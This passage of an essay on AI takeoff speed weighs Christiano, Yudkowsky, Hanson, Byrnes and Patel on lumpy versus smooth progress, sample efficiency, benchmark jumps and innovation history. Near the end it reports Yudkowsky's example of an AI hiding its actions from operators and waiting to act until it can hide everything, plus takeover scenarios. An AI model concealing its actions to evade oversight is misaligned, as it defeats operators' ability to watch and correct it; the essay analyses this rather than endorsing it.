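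These cases count against a rule that having 95 per cent of the design brings at least 10 per cent of the impact, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that a huge effect usually follows a long period of investment. Bitcoin did not transform the economy in its first year, and Amazon took many years to become a giant.

Yudkowsky also agreed that inventions often take a lot of work, but he questioned how much follows from this. The work may need only 20 people, or 200, and he thought core research teams often don't scale well past about 50. He said Christiano needs further assumptions to conclude that takeoff will be gradual: that powerful AI costs something like $100 billion, that several groups will each spend $10 billion first, and that $10 billion already buys much of the benefit. These assumptions are reasonable if capability rises smoothly with spending, but if it depends on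 a threshold, the first $10 billion might buy very little.

### Where a crowded field ends

Another reply concerned what counts as a field. Few people were researching heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers succeeded, but more were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships. In a 2021 comment thread, one critic imagined a small group building powerful AI with some new "Technology X". Someone could then defend Christiano's theory by saying that AI was crowded but Technology X was not. If defenders can choose the field's boundaries after a breakthrough, no breakthrough would ever count against the theory.

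Christiano answered that the same story could be told about fusion, solar panels or semiconductors. If obscure approaches often leapt past established ones, those leaps should account for a large share of progress in those fields, and he thinks they account for a small one. Another commenter suggested testing this with the average return on all start-ups, not just the winners. If start-ups earned 100 per cent while other investments earned 5, that would count heavily against Christiano's model, but an average of 10 per cent would look like a normal reward for risk.

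These answers work best when people fix the boundary in advance, by asking who leads at a task that many buyers already care about. Even then, it is unclear why more researchers should make progress smoother rather than just faster. The critic suspected the reverse, that fields become crowded because they offer many small improvements that ordinary researchers can find. If so, we could learn a lot about progress in language models from the number of people working on them, but little about an approach that hardly anyone has tried. Byrnes's comparison with the Riemann hypothesis raises a similar doubt, since a large community can miss a simple idea for a long time.

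Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, doubted that other technologies are much of a guide. In the discussion among Christiano and colleagues, he pointed out that general intelligence has already taken over the world once, in the form of humans. He compared worrying about the record of steam engines and telescopes to fearing that a bookshop won't have a certain book because most shops sell no books. Shah still found the record useful. If about one technology in twenty had made a sudden jump in something people care about, he would start with a 5 per cent chance that AI would do the same and raise it only for a specific reason. With nuclear weapons, the reason was that they used entirely new physics. Shah did not think the human brain was that different from existing neural networks, but he believed Yudkowsky did.

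### How much the rare advances contribute

Under Hanson's power law, whether small advances matter more in total depends on how steeply the number of advances falls with size. Suppose the number above a given size falls fourfold each time the size doubles. In a standard power law, the largest 1 per cent of advances then supply 10 per cent of the total value. If the number falls only 2.14-fold with each doubling, the largest 1 per cent supply about 66 per cent. Most advances are small in both cases, but most of the progress comes from small advances only in the first.

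One of Christiano's critics argued that breakthroughs that replace a whole industry may be rare, but it took only one, the car, to make investing in horses a mistake. Christiano saw the slow improvement of early cars as evidence of gradual change. The critic replied that those cars had done very little for years and then taken over. *Continuity Assumptions* suggests that examples like this settle so little because people have deep-seated intuitions about whether the world changes smoothly, and clever people can often fit new evidence to their intuitions.

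Programmers did not have to spend decades with a slow sorting method before someone found a fast one. Algorithms seem a promising place to look for jumps because a new method can change how the work grows with the size of the problem. To sort a million items, a simple method called insertion sort needs about 250 billion comparisons on average, while merge sort needs about 20 million. For ten items the two are about equal. But according to a history cited in the same discussion, John von Neumann wrote down a merge sort in 1945, the same year that Konrad Zuse independently wrote down an insertion sort.

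A participant who defended gradual progress thought that researchers typically find a fairly good algorithm quickly and that later progress is slow. This participant guessed that roughly 10 per cent of progress on problems people care about comes from big jumps, measured on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold gain counts equally. If algorithms for some problem had become a million times more efficient, the big jumps together would account for a factor of about 4 and smoother improvements for a factor of about 250,000. The participant admitted to having no deep knowledge of the subject. The person who had raised the question of algorithms accepted that performance usually improves more smoothly than ideas arrive, because turning an idea into performance takes money, work and further ideas.

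## The claim that general AI still lacks an ingredient

Several prominent AI researchers think today's methods will not produce general AI, however much compute and data companies add, though they disagree about what is missing. If they are right, small improvements to language models could continue for years without producing general AI, and whoever found the missing ingredient might gain a large lead. The size of that lead would depend partly on how much the ingredient cost to use.

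### Four accounts of what is missing

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, left in 2024 and started the company Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had gone through an age of research from about 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and was now returning to research. He expected another hundredfold increase in scale to improve AI but not to transform what it can do.

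Sutskever thinks models are bad at generalising, or applying what they have learned to situations unlike their training data. They do well on hard tests but fail at basic tasks. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, he suggested people may generalise better because emotions give them a "value function", a running sense of how well things are going. He later wrote on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements but "something important will continue to be missing". He has not explained how he would supply it. In July 2026 he said his company, SSI, had "research that is worthy of scaling up", according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

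Yann LeCun, who pioneered the networks behind modern image recognition and now runs the start-up AMI Labs, thinks AI needs a world model. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his definition of a world model as one that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the resulting state. A system with one can compare several actions before choosing. LeCun told the audience that language models would not reach human-level intelligence and that the industry's bet on them was "complete BS". He thought that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path.

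In *AI for the Real World*, LeCun explained why world models are difficult in an interview with Gamble, an investor whose firm has backed AMI Labs. If you let go of a pen balanced on your hand, anyone can predict that it will fall, but nobody can predict the exact direction. A program that has to predict every pixel of the next video frame wastes effort on details like this. LeCun says he spent about ten years failing with such programs. His current design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, predicts an abstract description of the scene and leaves out whatever is unpredictable. He makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where he thinks manipulating symbols is most of the reasoning.

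Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from rewards, thinks AI needs to learn from its own experience. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) describes a lecture in Singapore where he showed a video of an infant exploring its toys and contrasted this with models that learn from a fixed collection of human text. Patel's *Richard Sutton* (2025) summarizes his view that language models can't learn on the job, so AI will need a new architecture that can, and this will make language models obsolete. Companies already train language models with reinforcement learning, but they do so before release, and the model's parameters normally stay fixed during use.

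Patel also thinks models lack the ability to learn on the job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he recalls a dinner at which a biologist said that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thought this missed the point. He argues that employers value people because nobody has to build a training program for every small task in every laboratory. He quotes Beren Millidge, whose more favourable view of neural networks came up in the argument over Byrnes's forecast, as writing that models "still lack the critical core of learning that an actual AGI must possess".

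These may be four descriptions of one problem. A system that generalised well from a few examples could learn a job quickly, and a good world model might let it generalise that way. In that case, a single discovery could satisfy all four men. But an AI with an excellent model of how pens fall could still forget everything its user taught it the day before. If the problems are separate in this way, researchers would need several discoveries.

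### How much less data people need

Patel made the case with numbers in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay about sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to become competent at something. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel calls this close to a millionfold difference, which fits the upper end of his range. A model trained on ten trillion tokens gets 50,000 times as much data as the person.

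Patel thinks models have improved mostly because companies supply more and better data, one skill at a time. For each skill, hundreds of experts write examples and marking schemes, and the model may then attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times. Progress of this kind is granular, but his account allows for a lumpy advance later, because a method that learned as efficiently as people do could make much of that work unnecessary at once.

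One objection is that evolution did the equivalent of pre-training for humans. Patel answers that the genome is far too small to hold a trained model's parameters, which take up terabytes. He thinks evolution probably supplied good settings and goals for learning, but that the learning itself still happens within a lifetime.

Another objection is that people also learn from their senses, which LeCun uses as an argument against language models. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about a byte per second, so the child's brain has received about 10¹⁴ bytes. LeCun says this is about as much as all the text used to pre-train a modern model. By this measure children learn from about as much data as models do, but of a different kind. Patel points out that people who are blind or deaf from birth have the same general intelligence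 as everyone else, so the extra data can't be what makes humans clever. If he is right, LeCun's figure is weak evidence that AI needs video, although a blind child still learns about the physical world through touch and movement.

Larger models need less data to reach the same error, so scaling might close the gap. Patel's reply uses the scaling law from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper of 2022, by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues:

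error = E₀ + A/N⁰·³⁴ + B/D⁰·²⁸

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If a developer divides compute between them optimally, the parameter term is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times as large as the data term. With infinitely many parameters, the parameter term would disappear, and the data term could grow 1.82-fold before the error returned to its old level. The developer could therefore use 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. Patel rounds this to ten. The curve comes from much smaller models and may not hold for very large ones, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for size alone to close even a 50,000-fold gap.

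The most common reply is that pre-training is the wrong thing to compare with a human childhood. In a discussion of Patel's essay, also titled *The sample efficiency black hole*, a commenter argued that the fair comparison is in-context learning, in which a model learns from the text it is given without any change to its parameters. A model can learn a new programming language this way from a few examples. Another response, *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, accepts the figure but objects that it is "measuring the wrong loop".

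Patel had partly anticipated this. He wrote that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, whereas a model that has finished pre-training still needs data on that scale for each new skill. But his evidence is mainly that companies hire many experts, and a company whose model will use a skill in billions of sessions might pay for far more examples than the model needs.

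In-context learning is quick, but the model loses what it learned when the conversation ends, and it performs worse as the text gets longer. What a model learns through further training lasts, but the training takes many examples. People learn quickly and keep what they learn. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* relayed unconfirmed reports that SSI had a model whose parameters change while it reads a document. Such a model would be an attempt to do both. Sutskever did not comment.

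Patel also concedes that for many purposes the gap doesn't matter. No one would hire a person who had to read every public program on the internet before writing one, but a company can pay to train a model once and spread the cost over all its users. For work that no one can prepare a model for in advance, he says, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers find a better way to learn. In December 2025 he thought it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would manage this, but by June 2026 he treated it as an open question.

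### What happened to earlier claims

In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes such obvious things down. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a year later GPT-4, the next generation of the same kind of model, could easily reason about such things.

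His recent examples are harder to dismiss. In October 2026 he said that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can, and that no car drives itself under all conditions, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice (The Korea Times, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026). For AI systems, describing what happens to a cup on a table is much easier than clearing the table.

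The ARC-AGI tests provide a longer record. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced the first of them in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. When Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a prize for solving the test in June 2024, they said progress towards general AI had stalled and needed new ideas. Six months later OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent. In 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, verified a score of 98 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 52 cents per puzzle.

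Whether this refutes Chollet and Knoop depends on whether reasoning models were a new idea. If they were, Chollet and Knoop were right that something was missing, but the missing idea took only months to arrive.

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, comes closer to testing what LeCun and Sutton say AI can't do. It puts the system in unfamiliar environments, similar to small video games without instructions, where it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the environments. At release, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5 per cent. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16 per cent for that Anthropic model in July, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported 62.7 per cent for Astra on 3 September. Both companies had newer models by November, according to Zvi's *AI #195*.

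On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, the software that passes observations to a model, keeps track of what has happened and carries out its moves. The 62.7 per cent came from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company. The other harness had OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text a model can work with at one time. The record of a long game can outgrow the context, so what the harness keeps matters a great deal. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation uses the lower figure to compare models and does not claim that Astra is general AI.

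The 37-point difference between harnesses came from engineering around the model, not from a new way of learning, because the model was the same. The rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent is harder to explain. Two rival companies made large gains within six weeks of each other, so the cause was probably not one laboratory's secret. Patel's account of progress suggests that developers trained their models on many similar games. They might also have found a better training method, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

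A score can also rise suddenly without a sudden rise in ability. Suppose a game takes fifty moves and a single mistake loses it. A player who gets each move right 90 per cent of the time wins about 0.5 per cent of games. At 99 per cent per move, the player wins about 60 per cent. ARC-AGI-3 does not work exactly like this, but many small improvements in reliability could produce much of the jump.

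The gains still count against LeCun's statement to Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. A system with no ability to predict what its moves would do could hardly learn an unfamiliar game. LeCun could answer that a kitchen lacks the simple rules and clear images of these games.

Patel admits that people on his side have often had to revise their claims. If he had seen Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. Models acquired general understanding, then learning from a few examples, then reasoning, and each time he concluded that there was more to intelligence than he had realised. He expects to do the same in 2030. This is a reasonable way to learn from surprises, but it makes the claim that AI still lacks an ingredient almost impossible to refute, since a critic can always name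 another one. Patel has also made a testable claim. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in June 2026.

### What the ingredient would cost

A missing ingredient would help a small team most if it let the team train general AI with little computation. Patel's figures suggest that it might. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with five trillion parameters on a human lifetime's 200 million tokens would take 6 × 10²¹ operations, about 3,000 times fewer than GPT-4 took. That is even lower than Byrnes's estimate for brain-like AI, and a team with a few dozen chips could do the training.

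But a method that needs little data may still need a lot of compute. If the new learner did 3,000 times as much computation on each token, for example by rereading it and testing many interpretations, training it would take as much compute as training GPT-4 did. A small group might still discover the method, but only an organisation with a large cluster could use it.

SSI seems to be preparing for this possibility. Globes reported that it had just over fifty employees, but its deal with Nvidia will increase its compute about tenfold. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* gives its total funding as $8 billion. Singh also cites The Economist's count of 29 new research laboratories that had together raised $23 billion in two years. Byrnes expects the decisive method to stay obscure until late, but investors are now paying many groups to look for one.

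World models, the ingredient LeCun says is missing, would be hard for one team to keep to itself. He has argued for them in public for years, and Google DeepMind, Nvidia and several start-ups are building their own versions. The general idea therefore gives AMI Labs no head start, though it could still take the lead if its design turned out to be much better than the others.

Patel expects learning on the job to arrive gradually. He compares it to in-context learning, which was already impressive in GPT-3 in 2020 and has kept improving. In December 2025 he predicted that some company would probably release a feature called continual learning within a year, and that human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years. He expects rivals to try each new version, work out how it was done and copy it with small improvements.

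He accepts that a complete solution, if it appeared out of nowhere, could decide the race, because copies of one model could do millions of jobs and pool everything they learned. He expects the advantage from a partial solution to shrink as the number of copies grows. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal from their clients, but the millionth would rarely see anything important that the others had missed.

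## Why large insights, sudden jumps, fast progress and a single winner are separate claims

Patel's forecast for learning on the job answers several questions at once, and people who argue about takeoff often treat an answer to one as an answer to all of them:

- Does most of the total gain come from a few large advances or from many small ones?
- Does measured capability jump ahead of its earlier trend?
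- How fast does capability rise?
- Does one developer hold the gain, or do its rivals soon have it too?

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines progress as discontinuous when one advance pushes some measure well above what past progress would predict. The size of the jump is the number of years the old trend would have needed to reach the same level. In one set of chess ratings, for example, computers made a bit over five years of progress at once in 2007. The paper excludes measures that start from zero, because otherwise the first scooter of a new brand would count as infinitely many years of progress in that brand's scooters.

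### Many small parts and one sudden jump

In the wiki page *Lumpiness*, Issa Rice says he thinks a lack of lumpiness does not imply a continuous takeoff. AI might need many small insights that each make it a little better, which Rice takes to be Hanson's picture. But the small insights might instead do mostly nothing until one of them completes a set and the AI suddenly gets much better. Rice wondered whether anyone had discussed this possibility. Yudkowsky had come close in a 2008 passage, quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, where he suggested that general intelligence may be like a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added".

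Suppose an AI needs twenty parts, all equally hard to invent, and researchers invent one a year. The AI can do almost nothing for nineteen years, then works in the twentieth. If we credit each part with the improvement that immediately followed its invention, the last part gets nearly all the credit and progress looks extremely lumpy. If we divide the credit equally because every part is necessary, each gets a twentieth and progress looks like many small improvements. People may therefore agree on everything that happened and still disagree about how lumpy progress was, because they assign credit differently.

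The first atomic bomb is the usual real example of many improvements producing a sudden jump. A reader of a 2018 post by Hanson pointed out that many improvements each added nothing to the largest possible nuclear explosion, until together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons of TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump in explosive energy per kilogram at about 7,000 years of earlier progress.

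The bomb also depended on at least one large discovery, nuclear fission, so it wasn't just a combination of small parts. Needing all the parts can hide a gain until the last one arrives, but it doesn't make the gain large, so it explains little of the jump's size. According to AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, nobody knew that concentrating the right kind of uranium mattered until after fission was discovered in 1938, less than seven years before the first test. Even if bombs had grown steadily stronger over those years, each year would have brought about 1,000 years of progress at the old rate. Most of the jump came from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy.

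### One insight that pays out slowly

An insight can also be large without causing a jump. AI Impacts considers the possibility that intelligence depends on a single algorithm. If researchers haven't found it yet, capability might jump when they do. But they may have already found it in deep learning. In that case, the remaining work is mostly building enough hardware, and progress could be continuous.

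A new training method could be no better than the old one at today's scale, but have a compute-equivalent gain that grows as the 0.3 power of training compute. If developers used four times as much compute each year, the gain would grow by a factor of about 1.5 (4⁰·³) a year. After ten years they would be using about a million times as much compute, and the gain would be 64-fold. All of it would come from one idea, although no single year would stand out. Researchers have measured some real gains of this kind, which are called scale-dependent.

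If instead nobody thinks of the method until the ten years are over, developers will already have the computers, and the 64-fold gain will arrive as soon as they train a new model. The same insight then makes capability jump. Byrnes forecasts a jump like this, because a brain-like method that needed only one gaming chip would appear when vast numbers of those chips already existed.

### Small improvements that come ever faster

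The takeoff described in Christiano's *Takeoff speeds*, which is often cited as the case for a slow takeoff, is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's. Christiano's test is whether world output doubles over four years, which means growing 19 per cent a year instead of today's 2.8, before it first doubles in a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes Christiano as expecting an eight-year doubling first.

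Such growth needs no large steps. Seventy successive improvements of 1 per cent double output, since 1.01⁷⁰ is about 2. One such improvement arrives every three weeks during a four-year doubling, and every five days during a one-year doubling. If successive doublings took eight, four, two and one years, the economy would grow sixteenfold in fifteen years without any single improvement adding more than 1 per cent.

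Tom Davidson's model gives a similar picture for AI itself. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. He expects significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

A smooth takeoff might finish earlier than a sudden one. If AI somewhat worse than human researchers already speeds up research, human-level AI arrives sooner than it would without that help. For this reason, *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* recommends calling takeoffs "smooth" or "sharp". But the comparison holds only if the remaining research is equally hard in both cases. Yudkowsky objected that people who expect a smooth takeoff and people who expect a sharp one don't agree on when superintelligence comes within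 reach (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Someone who expects a sharp takeoff may also think much less research remains.

### Shared insights and private leads

Suppose five developers have equally good systems, and one of them finds an idea that makes training ten times more efficient. If that developer publishes the idea the same day and the others adopt it within a month, all five are soon level again, so a large insight has caused a sudden jump in progress without producing a single winner.

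One developer could also win without a large insight. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a scenario in which the leading companies stop publishing their work but keep learning from everyone else's. The best project starts a year ahead and leaks cut its lead to six months, but by then six months of innovation equals 15 to 150 years of innovation during the Industrial Revolution. If capability doubles every two years, a six-month lead puts a developer only 19 per cent ahead. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the developer's systems 64 times as capable. A developer whose own AIs did the research could progress that fast. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, also thought that someone could take over the world without a step change in anything, though she considered this less likely.

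### How the choice of metric can create a jump

Whether a capability jumps depends partly on how people measure it. Suppose five models of increasing size try to write out a 20-digit answer, and each uses ten times as much compute as the last and gets half as many digits wrong. If mistakes are independent, a model's chance of getting the whole answer right is its chance of getting a single digit right, raised to the 20th power.

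| Relative compute | Digits wrong | Whole answers right | Passes at 50 per cent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.004% | No |
| 10 | 20% | 1.2% | No |
| 100 | 10% | 12% | No |
| 1,000 | 5% | 36% | No |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 60% | Yes |

Only the last model reaches the pass mark, so success looks sudden. The raw score for whole answers stays near zero for the first two models and then climbs steeply. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances mean equal ratios, the same score rises most at the first step, by a factor of about 315, and less at each later step. The logarithm of the digit error falls in a straight line.

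Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used this effect in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* to explain many reports of "emergent abilities", which seemed to be absent from small language models and to appear without warning in larger ones. They argued that the sharp rise came from the researchers' choice of metric, and that smoother metrics applied to the same outputs would show gradual, predictable improvement. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* explains that a test that accepts only exact answers gives a sum with one wrong digit the same score as nonsense. Schaeffer also produced an apparent emergent ability in a vision model, where nobody had reported one before, by scoring it in the same harsh way.

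But the harsh metric is sometimes the one that matters. A bank can't use a program that gets 19 of the 20 digits in an account number right. The smoother metric is useful as a warning, because someone who tracks the error per digit can predict roughly when whole answers will become reliable.

Yudkowsky gives an example in which an AI's ability to hide its actions could improve smoothly while its behaviour changed suddenly, because its situation had crossed a threshold. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing from its operators would wait, because they might catch it, but one that could hide everything might act. He also argues that greater capability may barely raise world output, the measure used in Christiano's test. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day adds little to output if approval still takes most of the time. Yudkowsky therefore expects economic growth to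 stay at about 5 per cent a year until AI suddenly kills everyone, whether capability rises gradually or in jumps.

AI Impacts argues that value should usually rise more smoothly than technical performance. Suppose guns were a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers who could reach only 100 metres per second would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much per gun to reach 500. Bullet speed might then jump while value for money hardly changed.

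The atomic bomb seems to fit this argument. AI Impacts estimates that each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, or $111,000 with a share of the Manhattan Project's cost included. TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton. These figures are rough, and the TNT figure excludes the rest of a conventional bomb, but they show no clear gain in explosive power per dollar to match the 7,000-year jump in explosive power per kilogram.

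A commenter under *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* thought cost was the wrong measure and suggested using the time needed to destroy each target instead. Conventional bombers had delivered more explosive power in the Second World War than the two atomic raids did, but they needed whole campaigns to do it, whereas a single plane with an atomic bomb could cripple a city. Measured by time, nuclear weapons again count as a sudden jump.

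### What the historical positions combine

In 2008 Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights, a sudden jump, very fast progress and a single winner, but his arguments for these claims don't all depend on one another. A threshold like the one in Fermi's uranium pile can produce a jump after many small improvements, and recursive self-improvement concerns speed. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that the self-improvement argument describes what happens once AI matches people at every relevant task, but not how AI gets there. The argument implies a jump only if AIs just below some level soon run out of improvements to make, while those just above it keep finding more.

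Hanson expects small advances, fast growth and no single winner, so he and Yudkowsky disagree less about speed than about how large the advances are and who holds them. Christiano expects progress to be smooth and fast, and his argument allows for large insights as long as crude versions come first. Byrnes mostly agrees with Yudkowsky on all four claims, but his argument doesn't depend on self-improvement. Patel thinks AI lacks something important, and expects it to arrive in stages that rivals copy.

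Hanson's main reason for taking a local takeoff seriously was that a team which found a big enough lump "might jump way ahead of the other teams". A large insight gives a team that kind of lead only if most of the gain arrives before rivals can use the same idea. Suppose an insight is equal to three years of ordinary progress and rivals need a year to copy it. If the gain arrives all at once, the team is three years ahead for a year. If it arrives evenly over six years as compute grows, the team is only half a year ahead when rivals copy the idea. If nobody can copy it for ten years, the team eventually gets a three-year lead in either case.

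Even a long lead may not be decisive. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. Commenters under *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* disagree about whether the United States could have used those four years to dominate the Soviet Union. One thinks it probably could have and chose not to, and the mathematician John von Neumann did recommend a first strike. Others reply that it had fewer than 100 bombs as late as 1948 and only slow planes to carry them. They add that some American planners expected the Soviet Union to need 10 to 20 years to build a bomb, so they didn't know how soon their lead would end. One of these sceptics also thinks AI is a poor comparison, because the United States took years to mass-produce its bombs, while a finished program can be copied almost immediately.

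## How uneven innovation has been in other technologies

Hanson supports his case for small improvements with economic research on innovation in general. Some of this research compares how much a company saved by adopting a new process with how much it saved from engineers' later improvements to that process. If the later savings are usually at least as large, a history of only the famous inventions leaves out much of the progress.

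### Refineries, rayon plants and paper mills

Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, made this comparison for cracking, which splits the large molecules in heavy oil into smaller ones that work as petrol. He traced nine cracking processes that companies introduced between 1913 and 1950, and compared the costs of four. For each, he estimated the labour, fuel, raw material and capital needed to produce 100,000 ton-miles of transport. His figures for labour were:

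| Process | Hours of labour when new | Hours after improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Burton | 56.0 (1913) | 9.1 (1922) |
| Tube and Tank | 12.3 (1922) | 4.4 (1938) |
| Houdry | 4.7 (1938) | No figure |
| Fluid | 0.8 (1942) | 0.4 (1955) |

Improvements cut the labour needed for the Burton process sixfold. The Tube and Tank process that replaced it needed more labour at first, and so did the Houdry process after that, although it used only about a third as much fuel. The new Fluid process, however, needed only about a sixth as much labour as the Houdry process had when it was new.

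Enos concluded that improving the processes had mattered as much economically as inventing them. He gave no single percentage, but his figures allow a rough calculation. Labour fell 140-fold over the whole period. Improvements to three of the processes account for a factor of about 34, and the switches between processes for a factor of about 4. On a logarithmic scale, improvements therefore supplied about 70 per cent of the saving in labour. The same method gives about 80 per cent for fuel, nearly all for raw material and about half for capital.

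Not all of these improvements were small ideas, because Enos included the savings from building larger plants. Building larger plants is more like buying more compute than finding better algorithms. Enos also studied only processes that had succeeded commercially, and he called his choice of the invention behind each process "quite arbitrary".

It is also hard to divide the credit between an idea and its improvements. According to *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, the Fluid process, which cracks oil in a fluidised bed of catalyst, was no more profitable than its rivals in 1942. Its value came from fifty years of improvements. None of these equalled the original idea, and engineers could not have made them without it.

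Even the larger ideas did not belong to one company for long. Three inventors independently proposed continuous cracking in 1909, and four versions came into use between 1920 and 1922. When Houdry's process proved useful, a group led by Standard Oil of New Jersey set out to develop an alternative that avoided his patents, and had the Fluid process working within about six years.

*The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (Hollander, 1965) estimates how much each type of technical change lowered costs at DuPont's rayon plants. The data were unusually good because DuPont gave Hollander free access to thirty years of detailed cost records. Together, the technical changes accounted for a very high proportion of the rise in productivity. *Informal Thinkering* (Tremblay, 1998) cites Hollander and Enos as having shown that minor changes can together outweigh large, capital-intensive ones, though not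 that they usually do. Hollander studied one company that made an established product, so his comparison leaves out the invention of rayon itself.

Tremblay visited nine pulp and paper mills in Canada and India, spent 20 to 30 hours interviewing staff at each, and collected five to seven years of records. He found that occasional large changes did little to explain why productivity grew faster at some mills than at others. Long series of smaller investments mattered much more, as did continual changes that the mills never recorded as investments. But a new machine that every mill buys can raise productivity everywhere without explaining any difference between mills. Tremblay also noted that the small investments were often linked to the large ones.

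### What "lumpy" can mean

These studies divide advances into large and small, but advances come in every size. In *Lumpiness*, Rice asks how uneven a distribution has to be to count as lumpy, and whether a power law, like the one Hanson guessed for insights, is uneven enough.

In a Pareto distribution, the standard power law, the fraction of advances larger than x is (m/x)ᵃ, where m is the size of the smallest advance. A higher exponent a therefore makes large advances rarer. When a is above 1, the top fraction p of advances accounts for p^(1−1/a) of the total size of all advances. For example, if a is 1.5, the largest 1 per cent account for 0.01^(1/3), or about 22 per cent.

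| Exponent a | Share held by the largest 1% | Share held by the smallest 90% | Size of a one-in-a-thousand advance, relative to the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 78% | 8 times |
| 1.5 | 22% | 54% | 63 times |
| 1.1 | 66% | 19% | 284 times |

In the middle row, the smallest 90 per cent of advances account for more than half of all progress, yet one advance in a thousand is at least 63 times as large as the median. A field that produced a thousand advances a year would get about one that large annually. So Hanson could be right that small advances supply most of the value, and Yudkowsky could also be right to worry about a team that finds an enormous one.

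The exponent a is hard to estimate from a few cases. When a is 1.1, the largest 1 per cent of advances account for most of the total, but a random sample of forty advances has about a two-in-three chance of containing none of them. Enos's nine cracking processes are far too few to rule out such a distribution, especially since he chose them for their success.

### The citation test

In 2018 Hanson proposed a test with much more data. If larger advances earn more citations, a field with lumpier progress should have a more uneven distribution of citations. He relied on a paper in *Science* that compared disciplines by dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. A paper with 50 citations in a field that averages 10 gets the same score as one with 500 in a field that averages 100. After this scaling, citations in most disciplines follow the same distribution.

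If AI progress were unusually lumpy, more AI papers should have extremely high citation scores. Hanson proposed this test in his post but did not carry it out there. He expected citations in recent machine learning to be not much more uneven than those in most other fields. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said that the most cited papers receive a relatively small fraction of all citations.

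Hanson himself raised an objection a few days after proposing the test. Citations may depend on an advance's rank in its field, not its size. Suppose the best idea is twice as valuable as the second best in one field and a hundred times as valuable in another. If researchers in both fields cite the best paper most and the second best a little less, the two citation curves will look the same. Hanson thought this unlikely and wanted clear evidence that fields differ in lumpiness.

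The *Science* paper gives another reason for doubt. In its model, papers with many citations are more likely to attract further ones. This produces some of the unevenness, and it could happen in much the same way in every field. So the shared curve might mean that all fields are equally lumpy, or that citations are a poor measure of lumpiness.

Rice questions why AI would have to be lumpier than other fields, since the argument for a foom might work with ordinary lumpiness. That depends on how large an advance a foom would need. If an ordinary field produces one advance of that size every century, AI could be typical and still produce one. A typical citation curve for AI would therefore count against the claim that AI is unusually lumpy, but it would not rule out a local takeoff.

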